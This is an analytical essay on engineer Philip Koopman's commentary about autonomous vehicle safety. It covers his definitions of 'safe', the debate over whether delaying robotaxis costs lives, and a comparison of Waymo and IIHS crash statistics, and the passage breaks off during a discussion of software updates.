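# Philip Koopman's public commentary on autonomous vehicle safety

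## Who Philip Koopman is and where he speaks to the public

Philip Koopman is an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving vehicles. He taught for many years at Carnegie Mellon University, where he also earned his doctorate and now has emeritus status. His early research was on embedded systems, the computers built into machines, and especially on how their software breaks and how to fix it. He has worked on autonomous vehicles for more than 25 years according to Carnegie Mellon's profile page, *Philip Koopman*, and for almost 30 according to *Philip Koopman*, a short biography from the Boston public broadcaster GBH. Outside engineering, people know him mostly as a critic of the companies that run driverless taxis.

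A few terms recur throughout Koopman's writing. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven by a computer, at least under stated conditions. Those conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather and situations in which it is designed to operate. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. One robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city in any weather except snow. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US robotaxi business, and General Motors' Cruise was its main rival in 2023.

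A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers build one by breaking a large claim ("this robotaxi is safe enough for these streets") into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. UL 4600, an autonomous vehicle safety standard that Koopman originated and Underwriters Laboratories issued in 2020, is built around this idea. Companies that follow it are also expected to keep checking the argument after the cars are on the road. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) explain that each check pairs a measured quantity with a threshold and ties the pair to one claim in the safety case. For example, a claim might allow one incident of some type per 100 million kilometers. A single incident may be the one allowed, so it doesn't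 refute the claim, but too many across the whole fleet do, and the company then has to repair its argument.

### The blog and the newsletter

Koopman started the Safe Autonomy blog on February 24, 2018, splitting it off from an older blog on embedded software. Some of the first entries were reposts, including *A Driver Test For Self-Driving Cars Isn't Enough* (Koopman, 2018), which first appeared in December 2016 and challenged the idea that a car able to pass a human driving test deserves a license. He pointed out that getting a license requires both passing the test and being 16. Even a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly can't get one, because the age limit is a proxy for the judgment that a short road test cannot measure. The closest equivalent he could see for software was evidence of a rigorous engineering process. Much of his public writing similarly uses an everyday comparison to explain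 a point that safety engineers would consider ordinary.

Over six years he used the blog to post slide decks, shortened conference papers, explanations of standards and reactions to crashes. The entries from spring 2019, on subjects such as test planning for machine learning, were for people who build these systems. By June 2024 he was also drafting definitions for legislators and explaining what he thought of Waymo, which he said people often asked him.

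The last entry, *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (July 20, 2024), warned about failures that hit every car in a fleet at once and did not mention leaving. By then Koopman had a Substack newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, or was about to make it his main outlet; the exact date is unclear. Reletter's *Autonomous System Safety by Phil Koopman*, a directory entry from mid-2026, lists the newsletter as founded four years earlier but with only 112 issues at a weekly pace, which would go back to about spring 2024. His slides are consistent with a move around that time. They gave his personal website as the place to find him in May 2024, and Substack by June 2025. In the newsletter's *2024 Year-End Reading, Viewing & Listening*, published in December 2024, Koopman listed the year's output and mentioned that he had wrapped up his time at Carnegie Mellon. He may have wanted a mailing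 list because he was about to leave the university, but that is a guess.

The newsletter is free and is described as "100% Human-Written." The contents page of *Autonomous System Safety* (Koopman, 2025) lists twelve posts from May 17 to July 12, 2025. Five belong to a series on the ethics of AI in physical machines. Three cover Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin, and the others include posts on a Zoox robotaxi's collision with an e-scooter rider and a proposal to turn UL 4600 into a regulation. None of the twelve had more than ten likes, which suggests that his reach depends heavily on reporters and officials who repeat him.

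### The series with Junko Yoshida

In 2026 he added a joint publication, *Phil & Junko on AV Safety*, with the technology journalist Junko Yoshida. The two had worked together on podcasts for the *Ojo-Yoshida Report*. Each installment combines essays with a video conversation and a digest of the week's news. Koopman posts companion pieces in his own newsletter under titles that begin "What's the Deal with". *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, for example, provides a reading list for an episode on the people who help stuck robotaxis remotely.

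The tone is looser than in his solo writing, and the audience is anyone who follows the industry. At the end of the first season, Phil and Junko said in *Weekly News* that they felt "like the dog that caught the robotaxi" and summarized their discussions in five rules for AV companies. The rules call for a broad definition of "safe enough", openness shown in actions, a clear division of roles between computer and people, a realistic plan for rare situations, and respect for the limits of both humans and machines. They planned a second season for September 2026.

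### Talks, podcasts, testimony and the press

Koopman records most of his lectures and puts them on YouTube with the slides. *Philip Koopman Talks and Webinars*, a page from the engineers' professional society IEEE, points to one of the best known, "How Safe is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?" He deliberately reuses material. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, he collected several accounts of it, each in a different style for a different audience. He also posts on LinkedIn, and sometimes adds material from there to his essays. In a May 2022 blog post, he criticized Tesla's hard-to-find emergency door releases, then added a link about a Corvette death that a LinkedIn commenter had sent him.

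In 2024 Koopman appeared on podcasts from NPR and the *Wall Street Journal*, and he is a regular podcast guest of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group. In June 2025 he talked to Harry Campbell for The Driverless Digest's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety with Professor Phil Koopman* (2025) about leaving academia and about whether and how the industry had responded to the standards he advocates.

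Koopman is blunter with officials. At a House Energy and Commerce hearing in July 2023, Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told lawmakers that the technology would need another 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature, and that issuing permissive rules too early would benefit the industry to the public's detriment. Three months later, in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) told the board of San Francisco's transportation authority that declaring a safety victory at that point would be like collecting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon.

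In the press he is briefer still, and he often says that nobody knows yet how safe the vehicles will prove to be. Carnegie Mellon University reproduces several of these quotations. He told the *New York Times* that he did not know whether Waymo would have a big, embarrassing crash and that, going by the data, Waymo did not know either. He told the same paper that nobody knows how safe Aurora's driverless trucks will turn out to be. He is usually saying that there is not yet enough evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying robotaxis are dangerous, and harder to rebut. Readers who know him only from such quotations could mistake it for the stronger claim.

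### From validating software to defining "safe"

His message has shifted over the years, and three talks show how.

In April 2017 Koopman gave the keynote at a Pittsburgh workshop on the safe control of autonomous vehicles. He spoke about validation, which means showing that a system does what it should. Koopman argued that testing alone cannot show this, because failures in a very dependable system are so rare that the tests would have to run impractically long. Software safety standards therefore require a careful development process and use testing to check that the process worked. This approach is hard to apply to AVs because there are too many combinations of situations and faults for anyone to write down complete requirements, and because machine learning makes the design hard to see. Engineers know what a trained component does with inputs it has already seen, but often not what it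 will do with others until they try them.

He proposed that developers stop trying to prove the driving software correct and instead surround it with conventional software that checks where the car is relative to a set of "safety envelopes". The car may drive itself inside an envelope known to be safe and must carry out a failsafe maneuver inside one known to be unsafe. A person has to supervise in the gap between them, and developers make progress by shrinking that gap. The talk is by an engineer for engineers, and it discusses what "safe" means only in terms of where to draw the boundary.

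In a May 2024 talk, Koopman (2024) used a slide headed "What Do We Mean By Safe?" to distinguish several meanings of the word. Some are rhetoric, such as the slogan that safety is a company's top priority, which he illustrated with the safety pages of Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Motional. Another is positive risk balance, which means that an AV causes no more harm on average than comparable human-driven vehicles. He added requirements that an average does not reflect, including that an AV should not drive negligently or put unfair risk on particular groups.

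A year later he turned to his own profession's definitions. The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asked his listeners whether they would rather eat poison, something non-toxic, or something edible. In this analogy, a car that meets the industry's definition is only non-toxic, meaning not dangerous enough to recall. He also questioned the usual definition of a safety case, which refers to a specific use in a specific environment. It does not cover who prevents misuse or who copes when the vehicle leaves that environment. The driver does both in an ordinary car, so the definition is incomplete for a car without one. UL 4600 relies on a definition of much the same form. In another deck, Koopman (2024) tried to fill this gap by requiring the safety case to show that the system meets a comprehensive set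 of safety constraints, and by calling a system acceptable only if it meets all of them.

Koopman's argument has changed little, but he now aims it at a less technical audience, and non-engineers can use more of it. In the 2016 driver-test essay, he already remarked that avoiding stupid mistakes does not by itself make a computer a better driver than a person, and the 2024 slides list "Robotaxis won't make stupid driving mistakes" as an example of rhetoric. He demands engineering rigor in both. His 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety*, on AI that controls physical machines, continues the shift in audience. According to Embedded.fm's *514*, a podcast episode about the book, he wrote it for a less technical readership than his earlier *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, and it covers security, human-computer interaction and some negligence law, with robotaxis as the running example.

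### How independent he is

Journalists tend to present Koopman as a professor, and so as an outsider. He is an outsider to robotaxi operators, since his published biographies list no post at one, but he has had a stake in the business of checking their work.

Koopman co-founded Edge Case Research with Mike Wagner, and when he opened the blog he wrote that the company had been concentrating on stress testing and on creating safety cases for AVs. He was therefore publicly recommending the kind of work his company sold, though he did not hide the connection. The welcome post names the company, and he signed a February 2020 essay as its chief technology officer. Edge Case Research (2017) also followed up a meeting with a Pittsburgh councilman by sending a paper on the obstacles to making AVs safe. His later biographies omit the company and describe him as a consultant, without naming clients.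 He also testified as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 Oklahoma trial over unintended acceleration.

Koopman also has an interest in UL 4600. It is his own standard, he sells a guidebook to it, and it is among the industry safety standards he asks companies to follow. The guidebook probably earns him a modest amount, as most technical books do, and his larger stake is his reputation. An engineer who has spent years on a standard is less likely than others to conclude that the industry can do without it. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, and anyone can redo the arithmetic behind several of them, such as how many miles a fatality comparison needs. But his interests are a reason to treat his judgment about how much formal assurance is enough with more caution than his judgment about whether a statistic supports a headline.

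Koopman may be unusually independent of the autonomous vehicle industry. A guest on the Phoenix radio station KJZZ, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, complained that hardly any experts in the field work outside the companies. The guest then cited Koopman, "quite a skeptic", as having acknowledged progress in Waymo's data. The industry has also honored Koopman, with the Industry Legend award at the 2024 Self-Driving Industry Awards.

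He also praises companies, more often than his reputation suggests. On September 30, 2023, two days before the pedestrian-dragging crash, he welcomed a paper in which Cruise explained how it had calculated the human crash rate it compared its robotaxis against. He was glad the method was public, and he liked that Cruise had built a benchmark for the place where it operated instead of using a national average. But he cautioned that the human drivers in the comparison worked for ride-hail services in leased cars, and almost a third of them were under 30, so beating them did not mean beating the average motorist. He wrote that the study could support a statement that Cruise was on track by its own criteria, but not a claim of proven safety.

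Koopman has also both criticized and praised Waymo. On June 4, 2024, he called its claim to be saving lives misleading, and on June 17 he credited the company with impressive progress and said that its slow expansion, which others had criticized, now looked smart. He approved of Mercedes-Benz for following the rules on in-car games, which he thought Tesla had not done. In the summer of 2026, *Mid-Summer News*, from his series with Yoshida, reported an insurance institute's finding that robotaxis had a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers. "This is indeed encouraging," the pair commented, but they added that there was not nearly enough data to know about deaths.

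## What Koopman means by safe, and the case against him

Koopman gives his fullest account of what "safe" should mean in a 2026 essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He agrees with the industry that robotaxis should do no more harm overall than human drivers. He calls that "table stakes", and most of the essay is about what else he would require. His opponents don't generally deny that his other requirements are desirable, but they doubt that any of them is worth waiting for while human drivers kill about 100 Americans a day.

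### Two definitions and what each one misses

Positive risk balance, the comparison of average harm with human drivers, comes from a report for Germany's transport ministry, which also proposed other ethical limits, such as not choosing victims by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the industry usually picks out the comparison of averages and leaves out the other limits. People mostly state the comparison as deaths per mile. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting injuries and using human crash rates from the same operating conditions instead of a national figure.

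Koopman thinks even this modest test is hard to apply. A new robotaxi with every modern safety feature, driving slowly on good roads, will compare well with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Each software update also makes the past record a weaker guide to future safety. But his main complaint is that an average, even a perfectly measured one, doesn't show who gets hurt or how.

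The car industry defines safety differently, as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, its main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In practice, engineers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each until none is unreasonable. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard doesn't explicitly require anyone to add the hazards up. A companion standard, ISO 21448, uses the same definition of safety for cases where the car works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. The UN and EU regulations that *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined also use this definition, although both take human driving as their baseline.

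In the United States, this definition mostly matters through recalls. The road safety regulator NHTSA looks for a specific defect, such as steering wheels that fall off, or for a pattern of incidents it can connect, and the manufacturer fixes the problem. A car that crashes more often than others for no reason anyone can find does not get recalled. Koopman asks readers to imagine a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions and poor judgment, and no engineer can identify a fault. Nothing would trigger a recall, yet the streets could be much more dangerous than today's, where teenagers are a small share of drivers and their judgment soon improves.

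So checking the average and looking for bad patterns can each miss a problem that the other would catch. Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents that share a characteristic, such as a traffic violation, a design weakness or a vulnerable group of victims. He points out that companies already rely on this idea when they advertise that computers don't drive drunk, since drunk driving is a hot spot for human drivers. His examples for computers include failing to slow down near a playground and blocking an ambulance by stopping in a traffic lane to avoid a crash.

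### The school-zone thought experiment

To show that the average is not enough, Koopman supposes that every car in the country becomes autonomous tomorrow and that annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children in marked school-zone crosswalks, and in every case the car was speeding and had just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He asks which headline would prevail, the one about 30,000 lives saved or the one about lawbreaking robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren.

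Anyone who finds that world unacceptable, or just much worse than one with 10,000 ordinary deaths, cares about something besides the total. I think this counterexample refutes the claim that positive risk balance is all there is to safety.

The scenario is limited as an argument, though, because the victims are children, the cars are breaking the law, and every death has the same cause, and any of these could be producing the reader's reaction. The shared cause also suggests an obvious remedy, keeping the cars out of school zones until someone fixes them, and some of the horror may be at a failure to do that. Regulators would also surely order a recall, so the scenario defeats positive risk balance as a sole criterion but not in combination with absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo relies on both, at least on paper. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020)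 describes avoiding unreasonable risk as a fundamental safety principle.

A less vivid example in the same essay better supports his further requirements. In it, affluent passengers never die in robotaxis, but the cars triple the risk to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522 (the 2022 figure) to about 22,500, yet total deaths would still fall by more than 40 percent. Since there might also be no particular defect to recall, the robotaxis could meet both standard definitions of safety while shifting risk from their passengers to people too poor to ride.

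Neither scenario is evidence that real robotaxis shift risk in this way, and neither shows that delay would be better. A person appalled by the 10,000 deaths might still prefer them to 40,000. Koopman doesn't say he would choose the 40,000, but he concedes in a footnote that his approach may save fewer lives. He writes that public acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other requirements.

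Much of the essay is also a prediction about how the public will react, which could be right even if the reaction is mistaken. When a newsletter reader asked whether far fewer deaths would justify worse handling of some rare situations, Koopman replied that people would compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time. He said this was because society will demand it, not because it is optimal in utilitarian terms. In the essay he goes further and says the public would have good reason to react as it did to the school-zone deaths. The thought experiment supports his prediction better than it supports his claim that the reaction would be justified.

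### Eight thresholds and no trading between them

Koopman's alternative is a list of constraints. He offers them as examples, expects more to be added, and mostly defines them by comparison with people.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more net harm, on various measures, than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver |
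| No risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road-rule conformance | Obeying traffic rules except where a reasonable human would be justified in deviating |
| Non-negligence | No behavior that could cost a human driver their license |
| Standards conformance | Following the industry's own safety and security standards |
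| Net transport risk | Not making the whole transport system more dangerous by adding mileage or drawing people away from safer modes |

The rule for combining them comes from Herbert Simon, who proposed "satisficing" almost 80 years ago as an alternative to optimizing. A person who satisfices takes an option that meets a threshold of acceptability instead of searching indefinitely for the best one. Koopman sets several thresholds and requires the car to meet each one separately, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. He compares this to being shut in a room for several days with plenty of air and no water. A single-score approach instead weights each kind of harm, adds them up and approves the car if the sum is low enough. If a pedestrian's death counts twice as much as a passenger's, a car that prevents three passenger deaths and causes one extra pedestrian death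 improves its score.

He doesn't think better weights would solve the problem, because any weighting lets one group's concerns override another's, which he thinks is wrong in itself. But the trade-offs return when someone has to set the thresholds, such as how much extra pedestrian risk counts as "substantive". Koopman accepts that cost limits how much safety anyone can demand, so whoever sets the thresholds will be weighing lives against money and against other lives. His rule moves that bargaining to an earlier stage, where pedestrians and cities take part along with the manufacturer, which may be a real political improvement.

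Standards conformance is the only constraint in the list that concerns how the company built the cars. The others concern what the cars do on the road or to the transport system, so a fleet could satisfy all of them and still fail this one. Koopman, whose own UL 4600 is one of the standards, admits that this constraint is controversial.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, an executive at the US health system Geisinger, draws on medicine to argue the other side. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that if road deaths were a disease, "we would have declared war." In a *New York Times* op-ed, which Schneier quoted at length in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin pointed out that researchers end a clinical trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Slotkin thinks robotaxis have reached that point.

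Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, tries to explain why nobody has. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealized version of themselves. His main example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and held up traffic. This made the news although no one was hurt, while the deaths of about 115 Americans in crashes with human drivers on an average day, he writes, did not. His number is somewhat high for 2025. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives NHTSA's early estimate of 36,640 deaths for the year, or about 100 a day. The lower number does not weaken his argument.

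Koopman lists blocked intersections during a power outage among his hot spots, because a car that stops for its own safety can create risk for others. He and Slotkin agree about what happened, but Slotkin thinks the failsafe worked as intended and the public misjudges risk. Koopman considers the blockages a legitimate concern that crash statistics don't capture.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, from January 2026, applies the case to policy. It argues that a city has to decide whether to allow Waymo in particular, so the records of weaker companies are irrelevant, and that governments routinely act on much weaker evidence than Waymo's crash data. The article warns that many people will die "if we indulge uncertainty that isn't actually there." To the suggestion that other measures would save lives more cheaply, it responds that taxpayers pay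 nothing for Waymo, so a city can allow it and build protected bike lanes too. Koopman had argued in *The Greenwashing of Robotaxis* that the US could improve road safety without AVs, for instance with automated emergency braking. He is right, but that isn't a reason to keep robotaxis off the road, and I think The Argument has the stronger case here.

Delaying robotaxis can't cause 100 deaths a day, because they cover only a tiny share of American mileage. Yoshida and Koopman say in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* that any benefit large enough to matter for public health is decades away. This supports Koopman's case less than it appears to, because if holding back deployment for a year pushes the fleet's whole growth back by a year, the country eventually loses one full year of the benefit at full scale. That would be about 18,000 lives if AVs ever halve the current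 death toll.

Koopman's best practical reply is that the same arithmetic applies to a delay caused by scandal. General Motors effectively shut Cruise down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and Cruise misled regulators about the crash. If one company's carelessness could set back the whole industry, caution might be the faster route. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (July 2026), John Stossel reports that weekly robotaxi trips rose from 50,000 to 500,000 in two years, all after Cruise's crash. He also puts the argument about delay bluntly, saying that politicians who slow the technology have "blood on their hands."

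### Too many vetoes?

Another objection to Koopman's list is that each constraint, though reasonable, is also a veto, so each addition makes a good robotaxi more likely to be rejected. If a good robotaxi has a 90 percent chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 43 percent chance of passing all eight, and Koopman expects the list to grow. Some stakeholders may also want a veto for reasons other than safety. Stossel interviewed Luis Sepúlveda, a New York state senator whose bill would require a human driver in every vehicle for hire, and who said he wanted to protect drivers' jobs. Koopman leaves job losses out of his discussion of safety, but if every stakeholder has a say, someone has to separate safety concerns from other concerns presented as safety.

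He replies that the thresholds need only be "good enough". Robotaxis don't have to be perfect, and once they are no worse than human drivers on average, he wouldn't hold them back just to get a better average. In a companion essay from May 2026, *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, he says it would be hard to justify withholding cars that were already 100 times safer than people until they were 1,000 times safer.

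This answers the charge of perfectionism but leaves open how many tests there should be and how much proof each one needs. Koopman writes that a robotaxi that fails to meet the minimum thresholds should not be on public roads, and that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. If an unproven threshold counts as a failed one, every current robotaxi service should stop. He doesn't draw that conclusion in either essay, so he presumably accepts some other kind of evidence in the meantime, but he doesn't say how much would be enough.

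The conflict also shrinks as the cars get safer. A group can end up worse off only if the total number of remaining deaths exceeds the number it suffers now. With 10,000 deaths remaining, pedestrians as a whole could be worse off. If AVs cut deaths by 90 percent, about 4,000 would remain, and pedestrians would be better off than in 2022 even if every victim were a pedestrian. Smaller groups, such as schoolchildren, could still be worse off. The company figures that Slotkin cites show pedestrian injuries down by 93 percent, which, if accurate, is the opposite of a transfer of risk to pedestrians. The ban on risk transfer would then barely restrict Waymo and would mostly affect companies with weaker records.

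Net transport risk is harder to defend. Koopman wants to count deaths per head of population instead of per mile, because cheap robotaxis could increase travel or draw passengers from safer buses and trains. If people travel 20 percent more at 10 percent less risk per mile, deaths rise by 8 percent. A commenter on his essay agreed that taking passengers from safer transport should count against robotaxis, but objected to treating new trips the same way. People take those trips because they value them, and that value has to be weighed against the added risk. The commenter noted that strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but society wouldn't accept it.

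I think the objection is right, because a count of deaths per person treats a trip that someone badly wanted to make only as exposure to danger. The point about transit is stronger. The Argument calls it valid but prefers to keep it out of a discussion of Waymo's safety. One of its readers replied that Waymo is a service, not a car, so it matters whether its passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or a bus.

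### The slogans

Koopman has been answering simpler versions of the industry's case since at least 2021, when he published a "Dirty Dozen" list of myths in the trade publication *EE Times*. According to the summary in Critical Link's *Autonomous Vehicles*, most are arguments against regulation, such as the claims that it stifles innovation, that officials don't understand the technology, and that disclosing test data would give away trade secrets. His usual answer is that the industry has already agreed on safety standards and could follow them. When companies claim to follow the "spirit" of a standard, he suggests imagining an autonomous airplane whose maker says the same.

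The first myth is that human error causes 94 percent of crashes, so AVs will be safer. Taken at face value, the figure implies that AVs would prevent all but 6 percent of crashes, making them almost 20 times safer. Koopman explains in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* that the original finding counted cases where something else went wrong and the driver failed to prevent the crash. An AV would have to cope with those same problems and would add mistakes of its own. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that "human coding errors" may replace errors at the wheel. Koopman is right about the statistic, which doesn't measure how well computers drive. An advocate quoted in Stossel's article was still using it in 2026.

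The tenth myth is that delaying AVs amounts to killing people. In 2021 Koopman could answer that the benefits were all in the future and that ordinary cars were getting safer too. Robotaxis have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the claim that the benefits are all in the future is now much weaker for injuries, though not yet for deaths. This may be part of why his 2026 essays rely more on hot spots and constraints.

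Koopman has most recently criticized the slogan "Safety First." He writes in the May 2026 essay that no company would bankrupt itself for a small gain in safety, and that few passengers would pay $1,000 for a ride slightly safer than a $20 one. Investors did not put more than $100 billion into the industry out of altruism. People know this, so the slogan sounds false when a company repeats it after an embarrassing crash. Yoshida and Koopman add that companies use it instead of explaining what went wrong. *AV Industry’s Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, an essay in the same series, traces the phrase to older industrial campaigns that shifted blame to victims, with cartoon characters such as the careless worker Otto Nobetter and the pedestrian Jay Walker.

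Koopman wants companies to promise openly that they will meet the safety requirements of all their stakeholders. Once they have done so, he says, they may reasonably put profit ahead of further safety improvements. This follows directly from satisficing, but it is an unusual position for a safety advocate. A reader found his proposed message too long and too corporate, and pointed out that the aviation industry also says "safety first". The same reader asked whether society should accept AVs that are marginally safer than human drivers or insist on an improvement of several orders of magnitude. For average harm, Koopman requires less than either, only that AVs be no worse than human drivers.

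## Do the crash figures show that robotaxis are safer than people?

At a minimum, Koopman asks that robotaxis do no more harm on average than human drivers, which crash statistics can test. Waymo meets that standard for injuries in the cities where it has driven most, but there is still too little data on deaths to be sure. The other American operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates.

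### The two main comparisons

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows below were calculated from its percentages.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
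|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to compensate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any underreporting of those would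 make human drivers look safer than they are.

Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because traffic volumes come as annual averages. It also marks a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report, so the count of serious crashes could rise. That count is only three, so sampling error alone would allow a true reduction of between about 85 and 99 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that AV companies filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. That left 736 crashes. They judged that in 78 percent of these, a reasonable person would not have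 called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (between 60 and 75 percent lower, allowing for chance). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only two crashes.

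Teoh and colleagues call their coding subjective and warn that the results may not apply to other companies or new cities. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The two analyses differ most in their estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and the institute puts it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because the institute's figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas. The choice of baseline greatly affects the size of the result, but it is hard to find a baseline that reverses it. Comparing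 Waymo's full injury count with the institute's lower human rate across all cities, a mismatch that is unfair to Waymo, still leaves a reduction of about 55 percent.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." The factor is about 20 for serious crashes and between five and six for all injury crashes in Waymo's own figures, and about three for police-reportable crashes in the institute's. Koopman told a reader that Waymo's claims are overstated, and he had a point about slogans like this one, which don't specify the kind of crash.

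### Objections to the past record

In September 2026 Koopman collected his objections in a guide to the limitations of robotaxi safety claims. Some of these objections, if correct, would mean the published rates are wrong.

One objection is that the human baselines are weak, especially those from the Covid years. This can be checked against the institute's data, which match Waymo and human drivers year by year. Most of the Waymo miles in the study came in 2024, when Waymo's crash rate was 71 percent below the human rate. Koopman's older complaint, that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, is harder to answer. Nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. But to match Waymo, a sober and attentive driver would need less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. On old cars, Waymo cites an insurance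 study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Of the 64 crashed cars in the institute's study, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 were in crashes that caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied cars. This biases the institute's result, but only modestly. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, the 81 percent reduction would shrink to about 74 percent.

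The Argument took up this objection in its reply to David Zipper's January 2026 Bloomberg essay, "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers." The magazine pointed out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag deployments show about the same reduction as injuries. This answers the charge that empty miles bias the comparison, but those miles still matter for policy because they are extra driving. If half the miles are empty, an 82 percent reduction per mile driven becomes 64 percent per mile of passenger travel, at least when the ride replaces someone driving their own car.

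Koopman also argues that robotaxis can shift risk onto others by stopping or braking unexpectedly. The statistics do miss some of the resulting crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison omits this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or fired an airbag, and the Waymo was untouched in only two. Unless many more go unnoticed, such crashes are too few to explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

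Gizmodo's summary of Zipper's essay also stressed that much of the data comes from Waymo. The Argument replied that the company has to report every serious crash and that anyone can download the list. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, whose team checks those reports, told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, however, and even the institute had to rely on the company's own figures. False mileage figures could account for the institute's result only if Waymo had overstated them threefold.

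### Objections to predicting from it

The guide's other objections would leave the past rates standing and still make them a poor guide to the future.

Software changes matter most, because Waymo pools every release into one total. In March 2026 Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, and in June it reported 94 percent fewer over 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These totals overlap with each other and with the latest one, but more than a third of the miles to date came in the first half of 2026. A release that made the cars much worse would probably have shown up in the totals, though a new fault that causes one terrible crash every 50 million miles might not have.

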